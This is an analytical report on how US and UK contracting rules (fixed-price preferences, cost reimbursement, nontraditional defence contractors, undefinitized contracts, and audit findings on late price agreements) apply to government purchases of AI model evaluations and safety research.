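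The wording of the research exception matters most for AI safety. The order exempts contracts from the agency head's approval if they "involve research and development or pre-production development for major systems acquisition". A strict reading could limit this to research for major systems, such as new aircraft. The order's opening section points to a broader meaning, because it lists research and the development of major systems as separate examples of work that suits cost reimbursement. Part 16 removes the doubt by making research and development contracts a separate exception. But Part 16 may be narrower in another way, since a contract can "involve" some research without being a research contract.

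A study of why models mislead their testers should qualify as research. Running an existing test on a new model looks more like a service. Designing a new test falls somewhere between the two, and how it is classified could decide whether a $10.7 million purchase goes to the Secretary. Part 2 makes classification harder because its definition of advisory services includes "studies, analyses and evaluations" that support an agency's decisions. An evaluation that helps officials decide how to respond to a new model could fit that definition as well as it fits research.

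The emergency exception is almost the same in both texts. It covers contracts that support the response to an emergency, a major disaster or a contingency operation (broadly, a military deployment or call-up). The order refers to the definitions in Part 2, which apply throughout the regulation anyway. Those definitions take the meaning of "emergency" from disaster-relief law, under which the President determines that state and local authorities need federal help. A 30-day deadline for testing a model would not be enough to qualify for the exception.

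The timing of approval is a problem for those short reviews, because *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) instructs agencies to obtain it before they invite bids. Since an approval lasts for the life of a contract, an agency could obtain one in advance for a contract with a single laboratory and place orders as new models arrived. The memorandum, from the officials responsible for the regulation, also applies the requirement to existing contracts with at least 18 months left on July 15, 2026, and gives agencies until July 15, 2027 to justify them.

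### The case for the order and the lawyers' doubts

The White House argues that cost reimbursement allows vague deliverables and gives sellers little reason to control costs, while private companies often pay a fixed price for a well-defined outcome. It says agencies obligated about $120 billion in fiscal 2024 on cost-reimbursement consulting contracts alone. That figure shows how widely agencies use these contracts, but not how much money is wasted on them, and a fixed price would not have saved most of it. The comparison with private business is also incomplete, because the research on private construction that Bajari and Tadelis drew on found that buyers preferred cost-plus contracts for complex projects.

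Contractors' lawyers doubt that the change will always save money. Wiley's *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16* (2026) notes that a fixed price has to include an allowance for risks. The firm also expects delays while contracts of other types wait for approval, and warns that agencies might threaten not to extend contracts in order to make sellers renegotiate. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, expects similar pressure on large existing contracts, especially where agencies think they can define the deliverables. The order told each agency to review its ten largest non-fixed-price contracts within 90 days, excluding research and emergency work.

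The National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) predicts that agencies will increasingly divide work into separately priced deliverables. This could suit an AI evaluation, with one price for designing the test and another for each model tested. It would work less well if findings from the first stage changed the work needed in the second.

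AIA, the trade association for American aerospace companies, objected to a related change in the rules for research contracts. The rewritten Part 35 drops the old caution against fixed prices for research, apparently because Part 16 already covers contract types. Officers can still use cost-reimbursement contracts for research without the agency head's approval, but they can no longer cite that caution when a superior asks why the agency didn't use a fixed price.

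### Nontraditional defence contractors

While the order made cost reimbursement harder to approve, Congress removed many of the rules that govern it for a large group of Defense Department suppliers. Trump signed the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 on December 18, 2025, according to Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1826 exempts the products and services of "nontraditional defense contractors" from three sets of requirements, which Haynes Boone's *Warfighting Procurement Authorization* (2025) sets out:

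- **Certified cost or pricing data.** Sellers normally have to disclose the facts behind their price, and certify them as accurate and complete, when a large contract has neither competition nor a market price.
- **The cost principles.** Part 31 of the FAR determines which costs the government will repay.
- **Business systems.** The Defense Department sets standards for contractors' accounting, estimating, purchasing and similar systems.

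A company is nontraditional if it is not performing any Defense Department contract or subcontract subject to full coverage under the Cost Accounting Standards, and has not performed one for at least a year before the agency invited bids. The standards are detailed rules on how large contractors assign costs to government work. They exempt small businesses, commercial contracts and competitively awarded firm-fixed-price contracts. A large AI company that has sold the department only subscriptions would therefore qualify. The Government Contractor's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026), by the lawyers Alex Major and Franklin Turner, lists AI among the typical fields of such companies.

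A company can qualify for the label without being new to defence. Major and Turner argue that even a foreign arms maker with decades of American sales qualifies, because full coverage never applies to foreign companies. They also read the test as applying to each legal entity separately, so one subsidiary could qualify while another doesn't. They warn that the department's rules could change this. A company that loses the status regains it a year after it finishes the contract that disqualified it.

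The category is already large. In Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025), government-contracts lawyer Dan Ramish cited a George Mason University estimate that only 7.5% of the defence industrial base could not qualify. The category should grow further because the act also raised the threshold for full Cost Accounting Standards (CAS) coverage from $50 million to $100 million. Redstone GCI's *DoD Class Deviation Raises Full CAS and Disclosure Thresholds to $100 Million* reports that the Defense Department adopted the new threshold on July 30, 2026.

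The head of the contracting activity can reimpose the requirements by explaining in writing why this serves the government's interest. The department must then notify Congress within 60 days, which Ramish expects to discourage waivers. The exemptions don't apply to civilian agencies, so a company selling the same evaluation to NIST and the Defense Department could face different cost rules for each.

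### Reimbursing costs without the cost principles

The cost principles matter most when the government repays a seller's actual spending. They exclude some costs, such as alcohol, entertainment and lobbying, and set conditions for others, such as salaries and legal fees. Without them, it is unclear how an official would decide whether to repay a nontraditional laboratory's $500,000 retention bonus or its share of a headquarters lease. Haynes Boone asks whether the requirement that costs be reasonable disappears or whether auditors will treat it as inherent in reimbursement.

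Part 16 still requires these contracts to include the standard payment clause, which defines allowable costs by reference to Part 31, so a nontraditional company's contract could refer to rules from which the law exempts the company. Some limits should still apply because Congress wrote them into separate statutes. Ramish gives the ban on repaying alcohol as an example, and expects the department to write a much shorter set of rules. Major and Turner report that the department was still working on its regulations as of June 2026. Until those take effect, the safest course for both sides is to list the repayable costs in the contract and state how the seller will charge for processors that it also uses for other customers.

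The exemption doesn't remove Part 16's requirement for adequate accounts, so a nontraditional laboratory must still be able to separate the costs of a cost-reimbursement contract. The contracting officer must still find the price fair and reasonable. Major and Turner expect officers to do this by comparing market prices, which is practical for processors but much less so for a new kind of safety test, where an officer may have neither comparable sales nor certified cost data.

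The missing cost principles matter mainly when an AI company sets up a separate team for government work or prices it differently. Defence contracting officers may treat anything from a nontraditional contractor as commercial, and they must do so for services that use the same pool of employees as the company's commercial work and similar pricing methods. If the company's regular engineers adapted a model for the department at their usual rates, the work would count as commercial and cost reimbursement would be unavailable.

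### Other transaction agreements

Agencies with specific authority from Congress can avoid the FAR by using an other transaction agreement, a binding agreement that is legally neither a procurement contract nor a grant. The Defense Department can use these agreements for research, prototypes and, after a successful prototype, production. It has already signed them with several AI companies.

A prototype agreement must meet one of four conditions: a nontraditional contractor or non-profit research institution takes a significant part in the work; all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors; parties other than the government pay at least a third of the cost; or, failing these, a senior official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement. An AI company that qualifies as nontraditional can therefore meet the first condition by doing the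 work itself.

Under the agreement, the buyer can pay a fixed sum for each milestone, repay the seller's costs or combine the two. Part 16 doesn't apply, so the buyer doesn't have to check the seller's accounting system or show that a fixed price won't work. The approval requirement in Executive Order 14402 also appears not to apply, since it covers contracts under the FAR. This gives an agency another reason to choose this kind of agreement when costs are uncertain.

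The buyer loses several protections in return. The seller doesn't automatically have to certify its cost data, follow the cost principles or apply the Cost Accounting Standards. The government can examine the seller's books only as far as the agreement or a specific statute allows. Congress has given GAO access to the records of many larger prototype agreements, with exceptions for companies new to government audits. A buyer that agrees to repay a laboratory's costs therefore has to negotiate a cost ceiling, a definition of repayable costs and a right to audit. Milestone payments avoid much of this work if the two sides can define the milestones.

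### British rules for uncompeted defence contracts

Britain regulates the price directly when its Ministry of Defence buys without competition. Under the Defence Reform Act 2014 and its regulations, the normal price of a contract worth £5 million or more is:

price = allowable costs + profit rate × allowable costs

The seller must be able to show that its costs are appropriate, attributable to the contract and reasonable. The government sets a baseline profit rate each year on the advice of the independent Single Source Regulations Office, and the two sides adjust it for each contract. For example, they can raise or lower it by up to a quarter to reflect how much of the cost risk the seller bears.

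The formula applies both to fixed prices, which are based on estimated costs, and to contracts that reimburse actual costs. One permitted type of reimbursement contract pays profit as a percentage of actual costs, which American law bans. Another calculates profit from estimated costs, like the American fixed fee. Reforms in 2024 allowed other pricing methods in some cases, such as for goods with a market price.

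The British formula has no general exemption for companies new to defence. An AI laboratory that wins a large contract without competition might therefore have to justify its costs to the UK Ministry of Defence but not to the Pentagon. However, the formula applies only to defence contracts, and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is part of the science department.

### The types open to each AI purchase

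The table applies the American rules to five purchases. The classifications are inferences, and a contracting officer could classify a particular purchase differently. Only agencies with the necessary authority can use other transaction agreements.

| Purchase | Fixed price | Time and materials | Cost reimbursement | Other transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented processors | Yes, including a fixed unit price with an open quantity | Poor fit, since the buyer isn't paying for labour | No: commercial | Only as part of a research or prototype project |
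| Model subscriptions | Yes | Poor fit, for the same reason | No: commercial | Only as part of a research or prototype project |
| Custom model work | Yes, if the two sides can define the result | Yes, if the work meets the commercial conditions or no other type is suitable | Only if the work isn't commercial | Yes, for a prototype |
| Routine evaluations | Yes, and normally required | Only if a fixed price is unsuitable | No if commercial; otherwise hard to justify | Unlikely to qualify |
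| Novel safety research | Possible, including a set sum for agreed effort | Only if no other type is suitable | Yes, unless the agency treats it as commercial; exempt from the agency head's approval | Yes, for research |

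## Starting work before the price is agreed

The contract types compared so far all require the buyer and seller to agree on a price, or a formula for one, before work begins. An undefinitized contract lets the seller start before they agree on either. The buyer gets its results sooner, but it has to negotiate the price with a seller that is already doing the work.

Suppose the Defense Department learns that a developer will soon release a model with unusually strong hacking skills. It asks a laboratory to build new tests on a secure network and to start within days. The work isn't a commercial service, so the department may repay the laboratory's costs. The laboratory does too much defence work to count as a nontraditional contractor. The department sets a provisional maximum of $40 million, including profit. The laboratory spends $4 million a month for nine months, so the work costs $36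 million.

### From approval to a final price

Before signing, a defence contracting officer must get permission from the head of the contracting activity. The officer's request must fully explain why the work has to begin before the terms are final, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Management of Undefinitized Contract Actions* (2025). Under *Undefinitized Contractual Actions*, the chapter of the U.S. Code that governs these purchases, the request must also describe how waiting for final terms would affect the military department's needs. For the model test, the officer might write that commanders would go six months without knowing which of their systems the model could break into. The test is too small to need the agency head's approval under Executive Order 14402.

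The officer then agrees a not-to-exceed price with the laboratory and records the reasons for it in the contract file. The limits on early spending are percentages of this ceiling, even if the final price turns out much lower. With a $40 million ceiling, the department can commit $20 million before it receives a detailed price proposal. Raising the ceiling to $60 million for the same test would let it commit $30 million, which is most of what the job will cost.

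The contract also sets a schedule for reaching final terms. When the two sides sign, the officer obligates the first money. In the example, the officer obligates $12 million, enough for three months, and adds $4 million at the start of each later month.

After 90 days (the end of month 3 in the example), the contract can continue only if a very senior official, such as the secretary of the military department, determines in writing that continuing is in the department's best interests.

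Meanwhile, the laboratory prepares its qualifying proposal, which must contain enough information for the department to audit it meaningfully. For a model test, the proposal would probably give the hours of each kind of specialist, the price of processor time and the expected number of runs. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU) warns that sellers' first proposals may be incomplete, which prolongs the negotiations. The 180 days allowed for reaching agreement also do not start until the laboratory submits a complete proposal.

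The laboratory may have to certify its cost data as well. Miller & Chevalier's *Key Provisions for Government Contractors in the 2026 NDAA* (2025), a law firm's summary of the annual defence authorization act, reports that the threshold for this duty rises to $10 million for contracts signed after June 30, 2026. The $40 million test is well above that threshold. A nontraditional laboratory would be exempt, and GovWin IQ's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2026) notes that such a company can submit recent price history instead. That option would be little use for a test the laboratory has never sold before.

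The department then audits the proposal, and the officer sets a negotiating position on cost and profit. The law requires the profit to reflect the risk the laboratory has carried, so the officer must analyse that risk and record the result in the negotiation memorandum. In the example, the proposal arrives halfway through month 3 and the two sides agree final terms at the end of month 6. From then on, the laboratory works under an ordinary contract, perhaps with a fixed price for the remaining three months.

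### Civilian and defence limits

Civilian agencies use letter contracts under Part 16 of the *FAR Overhaul*, which sets its own deadlines and caps. The defence limits in the table come from the U.S. Code.

| | Civilian letter contract | Defence undefinitized contract |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for final terms | 180 days after award or before 40% of the work is complete, whichever is sooner | 180 days after the qualifying proposal or when obligations pass 50% of the ceiling, whichever is sooner |
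| Cap before final terms | Liability normally no more than 50% of the estimated cost | Obligations up to 50% of the ceiling, or 75% if the proposal arrives before they pass 50% |
| Exceptions | More time in extreme cases; a higher cap with advance approval | Agency head may waive the limits for contingency, humanitarian or peacekeeping operations |
| Continuing past 90 days | No special approval | Written determination by a very senior official |
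| Adding new work | Only if inseparable from the existing work | No separate limit in this chapter since December 2025 |

A civilian agency buying the same test would have to finish negotiating much sooner. If progress keeps pace with spending, the laboratory completes 40% of the work in month 4, when it has spent $14.4 million. That leaves the agency about a month to audit the proposal and agree a price. Spending would reach the agency's liability cap of $18 million, half the estimated cost, halfway through month 5.

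The Defense Department can obligate more. Without a qualifying proposal, it could obligate only $20 million, enough to pay for the work through month 5. Because the proposal arrived in month 3, the cap rises to $30 million, which lasts until the middle of month 8.

The higher cap doesn't extend the deadline. The contract must still provide for agreement by the date obligations pass 50% of the ceiling. In the example, that happens at the start of month 6, so an agreement at the end of that month is several weeks late, although the department can lawfully keep paying until then.

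The defence deadline also depends heavily on when the proposal arrives. If a laboratory takes eight months to submit one, the 180-day period does not start until then, and the only limits in the meantime are the 90-day determination and the 50% cap. A laboratory renting thousands of processors can reach that cap quickly. A small team of researchers spending $1 million a month under the same $40 million ceiling would take 20 months to reach the cap.

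The chapter's limits don't cover small defence purchases or special access programs, which are classified projects with extra restrictions on who may know about them. A special access program might include a secret test of how a model could attack a weapon system. The chapter also doesn't apply to NASA or the Coast Guard.

### What Congress changed in December 2025

The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 left the 180-day deadline, the 90-day limit and both spending caps unchanged. Some summaries could give a different impression, such as GovWin IQ's, which includes the removal of "limitations on the use of undefinitized contract actions" among the major repeals in section 811. But that section repealed only one of the chapter's provisions, which an earlier edition of the U.S. Code lists as a limit on including non-urgent requirements and on changing the scope of the work.

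The repeal could matter for AI testing because developers often revise a model during a review. The Defense Department can now more easily add tests of the new version before the original price is agreed, unless its own regulations keep a similar limit. But each addition can raise the ceiling, and therefore the caps. If the new version added $10 million to the ceiling in the example, the 75% cap would rise from $30 million to $37.5 million. The department could then commit more than the cost of the original job before agreeing a price for any of the work.

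Section 814 changed how the department calculates profit. The law already required officers to consider that a seller takes less risk when the buyer repays its costs before setting a price. Officers must now also take account of two risks that increase for the seller:

- **Costs before the award.** A laboratory might hire specialists before signing so that it can meet the department's schedule, and it would lose that money if the contract never came.
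- **Long negotiations.** Officers must recognise the extra cost risk when negotiations continue for more than 180 days after the qualifying proposal.

The section's text concerns only the profit the department allows, although GovWin IQ describes it as covering these costs. The provision on early costs is also narrow, because it refers to government schedules or price targets under an acquisition strategy, a formal plan the law requires for major programmes. A one-off model test may not have such a plan.

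According to the *Chairman's Mark*, an early draft of the act, the House Armed Services Committee wanted a change because it was concerned that the old criteria discouraged speed by reducing the profit of sellers that worked efficiently. In the example, the new provisions do little to solve that problem, as the profit figures below show.

### Why the seller has less reason to save

The Inspector General explains that the government repays all of the seller's allowable costs until the final terms are in place. It therefore carries nearly all the risk, as it would under a cost-reimbursement contract. Officials don't even have an agreed cost estimate against which to judge the laboratory's spending.

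By the end of month 6, the laboratory has spent $24 million of the eventual $36 million. Suppose $2 million of that paid for processors that stood idle while engineers repaired the test software. The contracting officer might challenge that spending, and the laboratory would have to show it was reasonable. But if the officer misses it, or the laboratory can defend it as a normal part of building new software, the $2 million goes into the final price.

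If the parties agree a fixed price after the laboratory has spent $24 million of a $36 million job, that price can encourage savings only on the remaining $12 million. An incentive contract has the same weakness, because a target cost set then can't change how the laboratory spent the first $24 million.

The way profit is calculated can make this worse. If an officer allowed a 4% profit on whatever the laboratory had already spent, each extra $1 million of spending would add $40,000 to the laboratory's profit. That would closely resemble the percentage-of-cost arrangement that federal law bans. Officers can reduce the danger by basing profit on what the work should have cost.

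Neither side has much reason to hurry the negotiations. The laboratory is recovering its costs, and each month it learns more about what the job requires. The department is already getting its tests and would struggle to replace the laboratory halfway through. Waiting also gives the officer six months of actual bills, which are much better evidence than a forecast for a test that nobody has built before. But an accurate price agreed near the end of the work has little effect on what the laboratory spends.

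### Withholding payment and reducing profit

The Defense Department has two main ways to counter these incentives. The first is to withhold payment when a qualifying proposal is late. The contract makes timely submission a material obligation, and the officer must record why they did or did not withhold payment.

The DFARS limits withholding to 5% of later requests for financing. If the laboratory in the example submitted its proposal two months late while billing $4 million a month, the department could withhold $200,000 a month, or $400,000 in total. The laboratory would presumably receive the money once it complied. If it borrowed the $400,000 at 8% a year for three months, it would pay about $8,000 in interest. A small company that is short of cash might worry about withholding, but it is a minor inconvenience for one with a $40 million contract.

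Some contracts put more pressure on the seller's cash. The U.S. Code's *Conditions for progress payments* limits payments that finance work under way to 80% of the work accomplished until the terms and price are definite. Financed this way, the laboratory would have received at most $19.2 million for $24 million of work by the end of month 6. Borrowing the other $4.8 million at 8% would cost about $32,000 a month. The House committee proposed allowing other types of payment before agreement, but the 80% limit was still in the law in April 2026.

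Reducing profit has a larger effect. Suppose the officer would normally allow 10% profit on this kind of work, but considers 4% appropriate for costs that the department has already repaid. These rates are invented, since the law requires an assessment of risk and doesn't set percentages. In millions of dollars:

profit = 0.04 × costs already incurred + 0.10 × costs still to come

At the end of month 6, that gives

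0.04 × 24 + 0.10 × 12 = 0.96 + 1.20 = 2.16

A 10% profit on all $36 million would be $3.6 million. The adjustment therefore saves the department $1.44 million, reducing the total price from $39.6 million to $38.16 million.

Each month of delay moves another $4 million from the 10% rate to the 4% rate and costs the laboratory $240,000 in profit. This gives it some reason to settle quickly, but less than the lost profit alone would, because the laboratory no longer bears the risk of an overrun on that $4 million. If 6% is a fair price for removing that risk, the laboratory is no worse off for waiting.

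The adjustment also penalises fast work. Suppose another laboratory did the same test at $6 million a month. It would reach the $30 million cap at the end of month 5 and have to pause. An agreement at the end of month 6 would give it

0.04 × 30 + 0.10 × 6 = 1.8

The faster laboratory would earn $360,000 less than the slower one, despite having done more of the work by the time the price is agreed. This troubled the House committee. The argument for the adjustment is that the faster laboratory carried less risk, because the department had already repaid more of its costs. An officer who wants speed could pay for it separately, for example with a bonus for early delivery.

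### If agreement slips to month 9

Suppose negotiations on the original test last until the end of month 9. The laboratory reaches the 75% cap halfway through month 8, with $30 million spent and $6 million of work left. The department can't obligate more money, and model testing wouldn't normally qualify for a waiver. The laboratory has to stop for six weeks or continue at its own expense. If it stops, it must pay its specialists to wait or assign them to other projects and risk losing them.

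The 180 days that began with the proposal end halfway through month 9. If the parties agree on a price after that, the law requires the department to base profit on the risk the laboratory faced on the day it submitted its proposal. On that day, the laboratory had spent only $10 million and had $26 million of work left.

| When the two sides agree | Costs that earn 4% | Costs that earn 10% | Profit |
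|---|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | None | $36m | $3.60m |
| End of month 6 | $24m | $12m | $2.16m |
| Just before the 180 days end | $30m | $6m | $1.80m |
| End of month 9 | $10m | $26m | $3.00m |

The laboratory's profit rises by $1.2 million if the parties agree on the price just after the 180 days instead of just before. The new provision on long negotiations could raise it further.

This rule puts pressure on the department to settle in time. It also protects a laboratory that submitted a good proposal promptly and then waited months for an overworked buying office. But the rule applies no matter who caused the delay, so a laboratory that reached month 9 without an agreement would have a strong reason to raise one more question and let the deadline pass, although the pause in its funding would offset part of the gain.

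The department can avoid most of this by settling earlier. Army buyers often missed the deadline on the contracts the Inspector General reviewed, so settling in month 9 is a realistic possibility.

### When the buyer sets the price alone

If the two sides can't agree, the contracting officer can set the terms without the seller's consent. Under a civilian letter contract, the officer must first make all reasonable efforts to negotiate and then get approval from the head of the contracting activity. The price or fee must be reasonable under the regulation's pricing rules and cost principles. The standard clause requires the seller to keep working, but the seller can appeal.

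For Defense Department contracts worth more than $50 million, the top acquisition official of the military department must also approve the decision in writing. If another part of the Defense Department made the purchase, that approval must come from the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment. The officer must give the seller a copy of the approval and then wait 30 days. This procedure wouldn't apply to the $40 million test.

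In December 2024, Congress made it easier for sellers to challenge these decisions. According to Crowell & Moring's *Congress Has Spoken* (2025), a seller previously had to submit a separate claim to the contracting officer who had set the price, and could appeal only after that officer had considered it. A defence seller can now go directly to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. The law firm, which advises contractors, argues that the government may also have to justify its price first, though both sides will probably need to produce evidence.

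For a new kind of AI test with no comparable sales, the dispute would probably be about how much the laboratory spent, how many runs it needed and how much profit it deserved. The officer would need specialists who could explain why, for example, 2,000 runs would have been enough when the laboratory did 5,000.

The department's power to set a price still gives it some leverage, because a laboratory that refuses every offer might end up with a lower price. Crowell & Moring reports that officers sometimes impose a low price after years of negotiation. But the department may want the same laboratory to test the next model, and an officer who needs its cooperation will be reluctant to start a legal dispute.

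### The case for starting early

The main argument for an undefinitized contract is that some delays do more harm than the waste it might cause. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the Army used these contracts to supply Ukraine and replace weapons taken from American stocks. In the AI example, negotiating first might delay the tests by five months. If starting early led the laboratory to waste 10% of the $24 million it spent before the agreement, that would be $2.4 million. Starting early could still be worthwhile if the tests revealed a serious weakness in military networks before attackers could use the model to find it, but it would not be if the department had no plans to act on the results.

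Early commitment also helps the laboratory prepare. Few companies would reserve large amounts of processor time or hire scarce specialists on an informal promise. A binding contract assures the laboratory that it will be paid for these preparations, up to the funds available.

The tool is less useful for a very short test, because the laboratory's best people would be writing a price proposal when they should be testing the model. If the laboratory spends evenly through a 30-day test, a civilian agency reaches the 40% point on day 12, and the Defense Department reaches half the expected cost on day 15. If the ceiling is close to the expected cost, the department must have a qualifying proposal by day 15 to keep adding money.

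A basic ordering agreement would suit these reviews better. The two sides settle the standard clauses, the pricing method and a description of the work in advance, and the agency places an order when a model arrives. The *FAR Overhaul* allows work on an order to start before its price is final if the order has a ceiling price and either the agreement provides for early pricing or the need is compelling and unusually urgent. Agencies may never price an entire order retroactively, so the two sides must settle the price before the test is over. They could do that quickly if the agreement already fixed the hourly rates and the price of processor time, and only the quantities were left to agree.

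Economists have also defended open terms on the grounds of uncertainty rather than urgency. Crocker and Reynolds (1993), in *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts*, studied the Air Force's purchases of jet engines. They argued that the best contract leaves more open when uncertainty is high, because a detailed contract protects each side from the other's opportunism but takes more time and money to write when nobody can predict the work. Consistent with this, the Air Force's contracts were less complete when technical or future conditions were harder to foresee, and more complete when the engine maker seemed likelier to take advantage of gaps.

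The same reasoning could apply to a new AI evaluation, where a detailed specification might be obsolete after the first week of testing. The study shows that the Air Force's choices were consistent with keeping total contracting costs low, but it doesn't measure how much money the open contracts saved. Engine makers also expected to sell to the Air Force for decades, which gave them a reason to behave well that a laboratory hired for a single test wouldn't have.

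To use one of these contracts, an officer has to show that the work can't wait. Uncertainty about the cost may be an economic reason to use one, but it isn't enough legally. For an unpredictable safety study with no deadline, the agency could negotiate a cost-reimbursement contract, which would leave much of the work flexible but settle the fee and the estimated cost before the laboratory spent anything.

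## Reaching a final price on time, and what audits found

Defence buyers who start work before agreeing a price usually have about six months to settle it, and auditors have repeatedly found that around half take longer. The audits mostly covered contracts for missiles, vehicles, aircraft parts and repairs, but several causes of delay, especially changing requirements and a supplier with no competitors, would probably be at least as likely in a test of a new AI model.

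### How often buyers missed the deadline

In its 2007 review, GAO examined a random sample of 77 undefinitized contracts, mostly from fiscal 2004 and 2005, at six military buying commands and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. It read the contract files and interviewed the officers responsible. On 46 of the 77 contracts (60%), the two sides took more than 180 days from award to agree final terms. Sixteen took a year or more, and the slowest took over 600 days. The rules of the time allowed a further 180 days once a qualifying proposal arrived, and nine of the late contracts had this extension or a waiver. The other 37 (48% of the sample) were late without permission.

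The DoD Inspector General's *Summary Report on DoD's Management of Undefinitized Contractual Actions* (2012) combined audits at five commands. It covered 251 contracts from fiscal 2004 to 2009, with ceilings totalling about $15 billion, and classed 132 of them (53%) as late. These took an average of 363 days from signing to final terms. The summary cites the law's deadline of 180 days from the seller's proposal, but some of its figures don't fit that deadline. For example, late contracts at the Marine Corps Systems Command averaged 96 days from proposal to agreement. They were slow because the proposals took an average of 307 days to arrive.

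The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Military Department Management of Undefinitized Contract Actions* (2020) measured time from the proposal more consistently. The auditors chose 30 contracts from each of the Army, Navy and Air Force, containing 116 undefinitized actions worth $10.9 billion in total. Of these actions, 53 (46%), worth $4.8 billion, were late, taking 181 to 706 days from proposal to agreement.

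The Department of Defense Inspector General's 2025 audit covered 18 Army contracts related to supplying Ukraine or replacing weapons sent there. The Army signed them between February 2022 and September 2023, with ceilings totalling $6.2 billion. Sellers submitted 12 of the 18 proposals late. The Army also took more than 180 days after the proposal to settle the final price on 12 contracts, though not the same 12, and had waivers for only three of those.

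The same office's 2021 audit found that a much higher share of contracts were late, but by much less time. The Army Corps of Engineers used 30 undefinitized contracts to convert buildings into temporary hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic. It met the agreed schedule on two and was between one and 26 days late on the other 28.

| Audit | Sample | Deadline tested | Late | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
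| GAO, 2007 | 77 contracts, mostly fiscal 2004–05 | 180 days from award | 46 (60%); 37 (48%) without an extension or waiver | 16 took a year or more from award |
| DoD Inspector General, 2012 | 251 contracts, fiscal 2004–09 | 180 days; starting point unclear | 132 (53%) | Late contracts averaged 363 days from award |
| DoD Inspector General, 2020 | 116 actions, 2012–17 | 180 days from proposal | 53 (46%) | 181 to 706 days from proposal |
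| Department of Defense Inspector General, 2021 | 30 hospital conversions | Dates in each contract | 28 (93%) | 1 to 26 days past the agreed date |
| Department of Defense Inspector General, 2025 | 18 Army contracts, 2022–23 | 180 days from proposal | 12 (67%); 9 (50%) without a waiver | 195 to 484 days from proposal, with some still open |

These percentages don't show whether performance improved or worsened. The 2012 and 2025 auditors did not choose their samples at random, and GAO warned against generalising from its own. The change in the starting point also makes later results look better. For example, the DoD Inspector General's 2020 audit describes an Air Force contract that met the deadline despite going 358 days without a final price. The proposal took 202 days to arrive, and negotiations took another 156.

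The published figures allow a rough comparison using GAO's older test. In the 2020 sample, at least 58 of the 116 actions took more than 180 days from award, counting the 53 late ones and at least five of those on time. In the 2025 sample, at least 14 of 18 did. One of these was the largest contract in the sample, an order with a ceiling of $1.75 billion that still had no final price 19 months after award. The auditors marked the 180-day test as not applicable to it.

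The 2020 auditors also applied only half of the legal test. They checked whether agreement came within 180 days, but not whether it came before obligations passed 50% of the ceiling, because just one action had broken the spending caps. But a contract can stay within the 75% cap and still pass 50% before its price is agreed, as the $40 million model test did in month 6. The auditors would have counted its agreement at the end of that month as on time.

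Auditors may also have missed some contracts. In 2007, the federal procurement database identified letter contracts but not undefinitized orders or modifications, and one Air Force centre had 91 undefinitized orders worth $525 million. The 2020 auditors checked the records of seven buying offices and found that the database listed 103 undefinitized actions as ordinary and 299 ordinary actions as undefinitized. They also found that 17 actions worth $2.1 billion were missing from the department's reports to Congress.

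Buyers did better at keeping to the spending caps than at meeting the deadlines. The 2012 summary found 64 contracts over the limits, but 54 of these came from the Marine Corps command, whose staff hadn't known the limits existed. The command complied on all 21 contracts it signed after August 2008. The later audits found one breach among 116 actions and none among the 18 Army contracts. An officer can check a spending cap without anyone else's help, but reaching agreement by a deadline also depends on the seller, the auditors and whoever sets the requirements.

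### Why agreement came late

Late proposals were the most common reason for delay in GAO's review, cited for 23 contracts. The seller isn't always to blame. On a $238 million order for radar systems in 2022, the Army gave the company 34 days to submit its proposal, although the contracting officer knew it usually took about 90. In the 18 Army contracts, the time allowed ranged from 10 to 250 days. More realistic deadlines would have prevented only some of the lateness, because the company given 250 days was still 117 days late.

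Requirements often changed after the work began. In August 2022, the Army ordered two air-defence missile systems, then asked the company to price six more, along with an extra launcher and other equipment. It didn't extend the proposal's due date, and the proposal arrived 77 days late. In a case from the 2020 audit, the Army had a proposal before it signed the contract but then changed its requirements. The company had to update the proposal four times, and reaching agreement took 329 days.

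Company representatives told GAO that they struggled to write an adequate proposal when the government was unsure what it wanted. A laboratory testing an unreleased model could easily have this problem. If the developer supplies a new version in week three and the agency adds a new category of risk in week five, the experts running the tests also have to recalculate the laboratory's staff hours and processor time twice.

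Both sides have even less reason to hurry when the buyer commits a lot of money early. GAO found that buyers had committed about half the ceiling or more at signing on 60 of the 77 contracts. It recommended smaller initial amounts, and in 2008 the department told its officers to fund only what the seller expected to spend before the two sides reached agreement. The DoD Inspector General checked 68 contracts signed after that instruction and reported in a 2012 summary that buyers had still committed the maximum on 45 of them.

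Staff shortages made some delays worse. Several contracting officers told GAO that an undefinitized contract takes twice the work of an ordinary one, because they award it once and then negotiate it again. After the award, they often turned to more urgent purchases. One officer left for another job, and the successor didn't realize at first that the contract still had no final price, so nobody worked on it for over a year. A computer error removed another contract from the local tracking list. The 2012 summary attributes 29 late contracts to personnel shortages, but 26 of these were at the Marine Corps command and only three were at the other four offices.

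Briseño (2026) reported in *DOD Watchdog Finds Army's Ukraine Contracts Oversight Lax* that inadequate staffing had impeded the Army's oversight of $4.5 billion in service contracts awarded without competition. The audit examined whether suppliers delivered what they had promised, not how soon the two sides agreed on a price.

Checking the proposal also takes a large share of the 180 days. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which examines suppliers' costs for the Department of Defense, told the department's Inspector General that a proposal audit typically takes about 90 days. On the first part of the radar order, the Army received the proposal on January 6, 2023, requested an audit 21 days later and had the results 68 days after that. It agreed on terms 201 days after receiving the proposal. If the officer had requested the audit on the first day and the other steps had taken the same time,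 the Army would have met the deadline exactly.

The audit agency works faster when the proposal is complete, and companies must fill in a checklist showing where each piece of required information is. On 7 of the 16 contracts that needed a checklist, the officers sent the proposal for audit without reading it. A new AI evaluation would probably take longer than average to audit, because the agency would have few similar projects to compare it with when judging the number of runs or the price of processor time.

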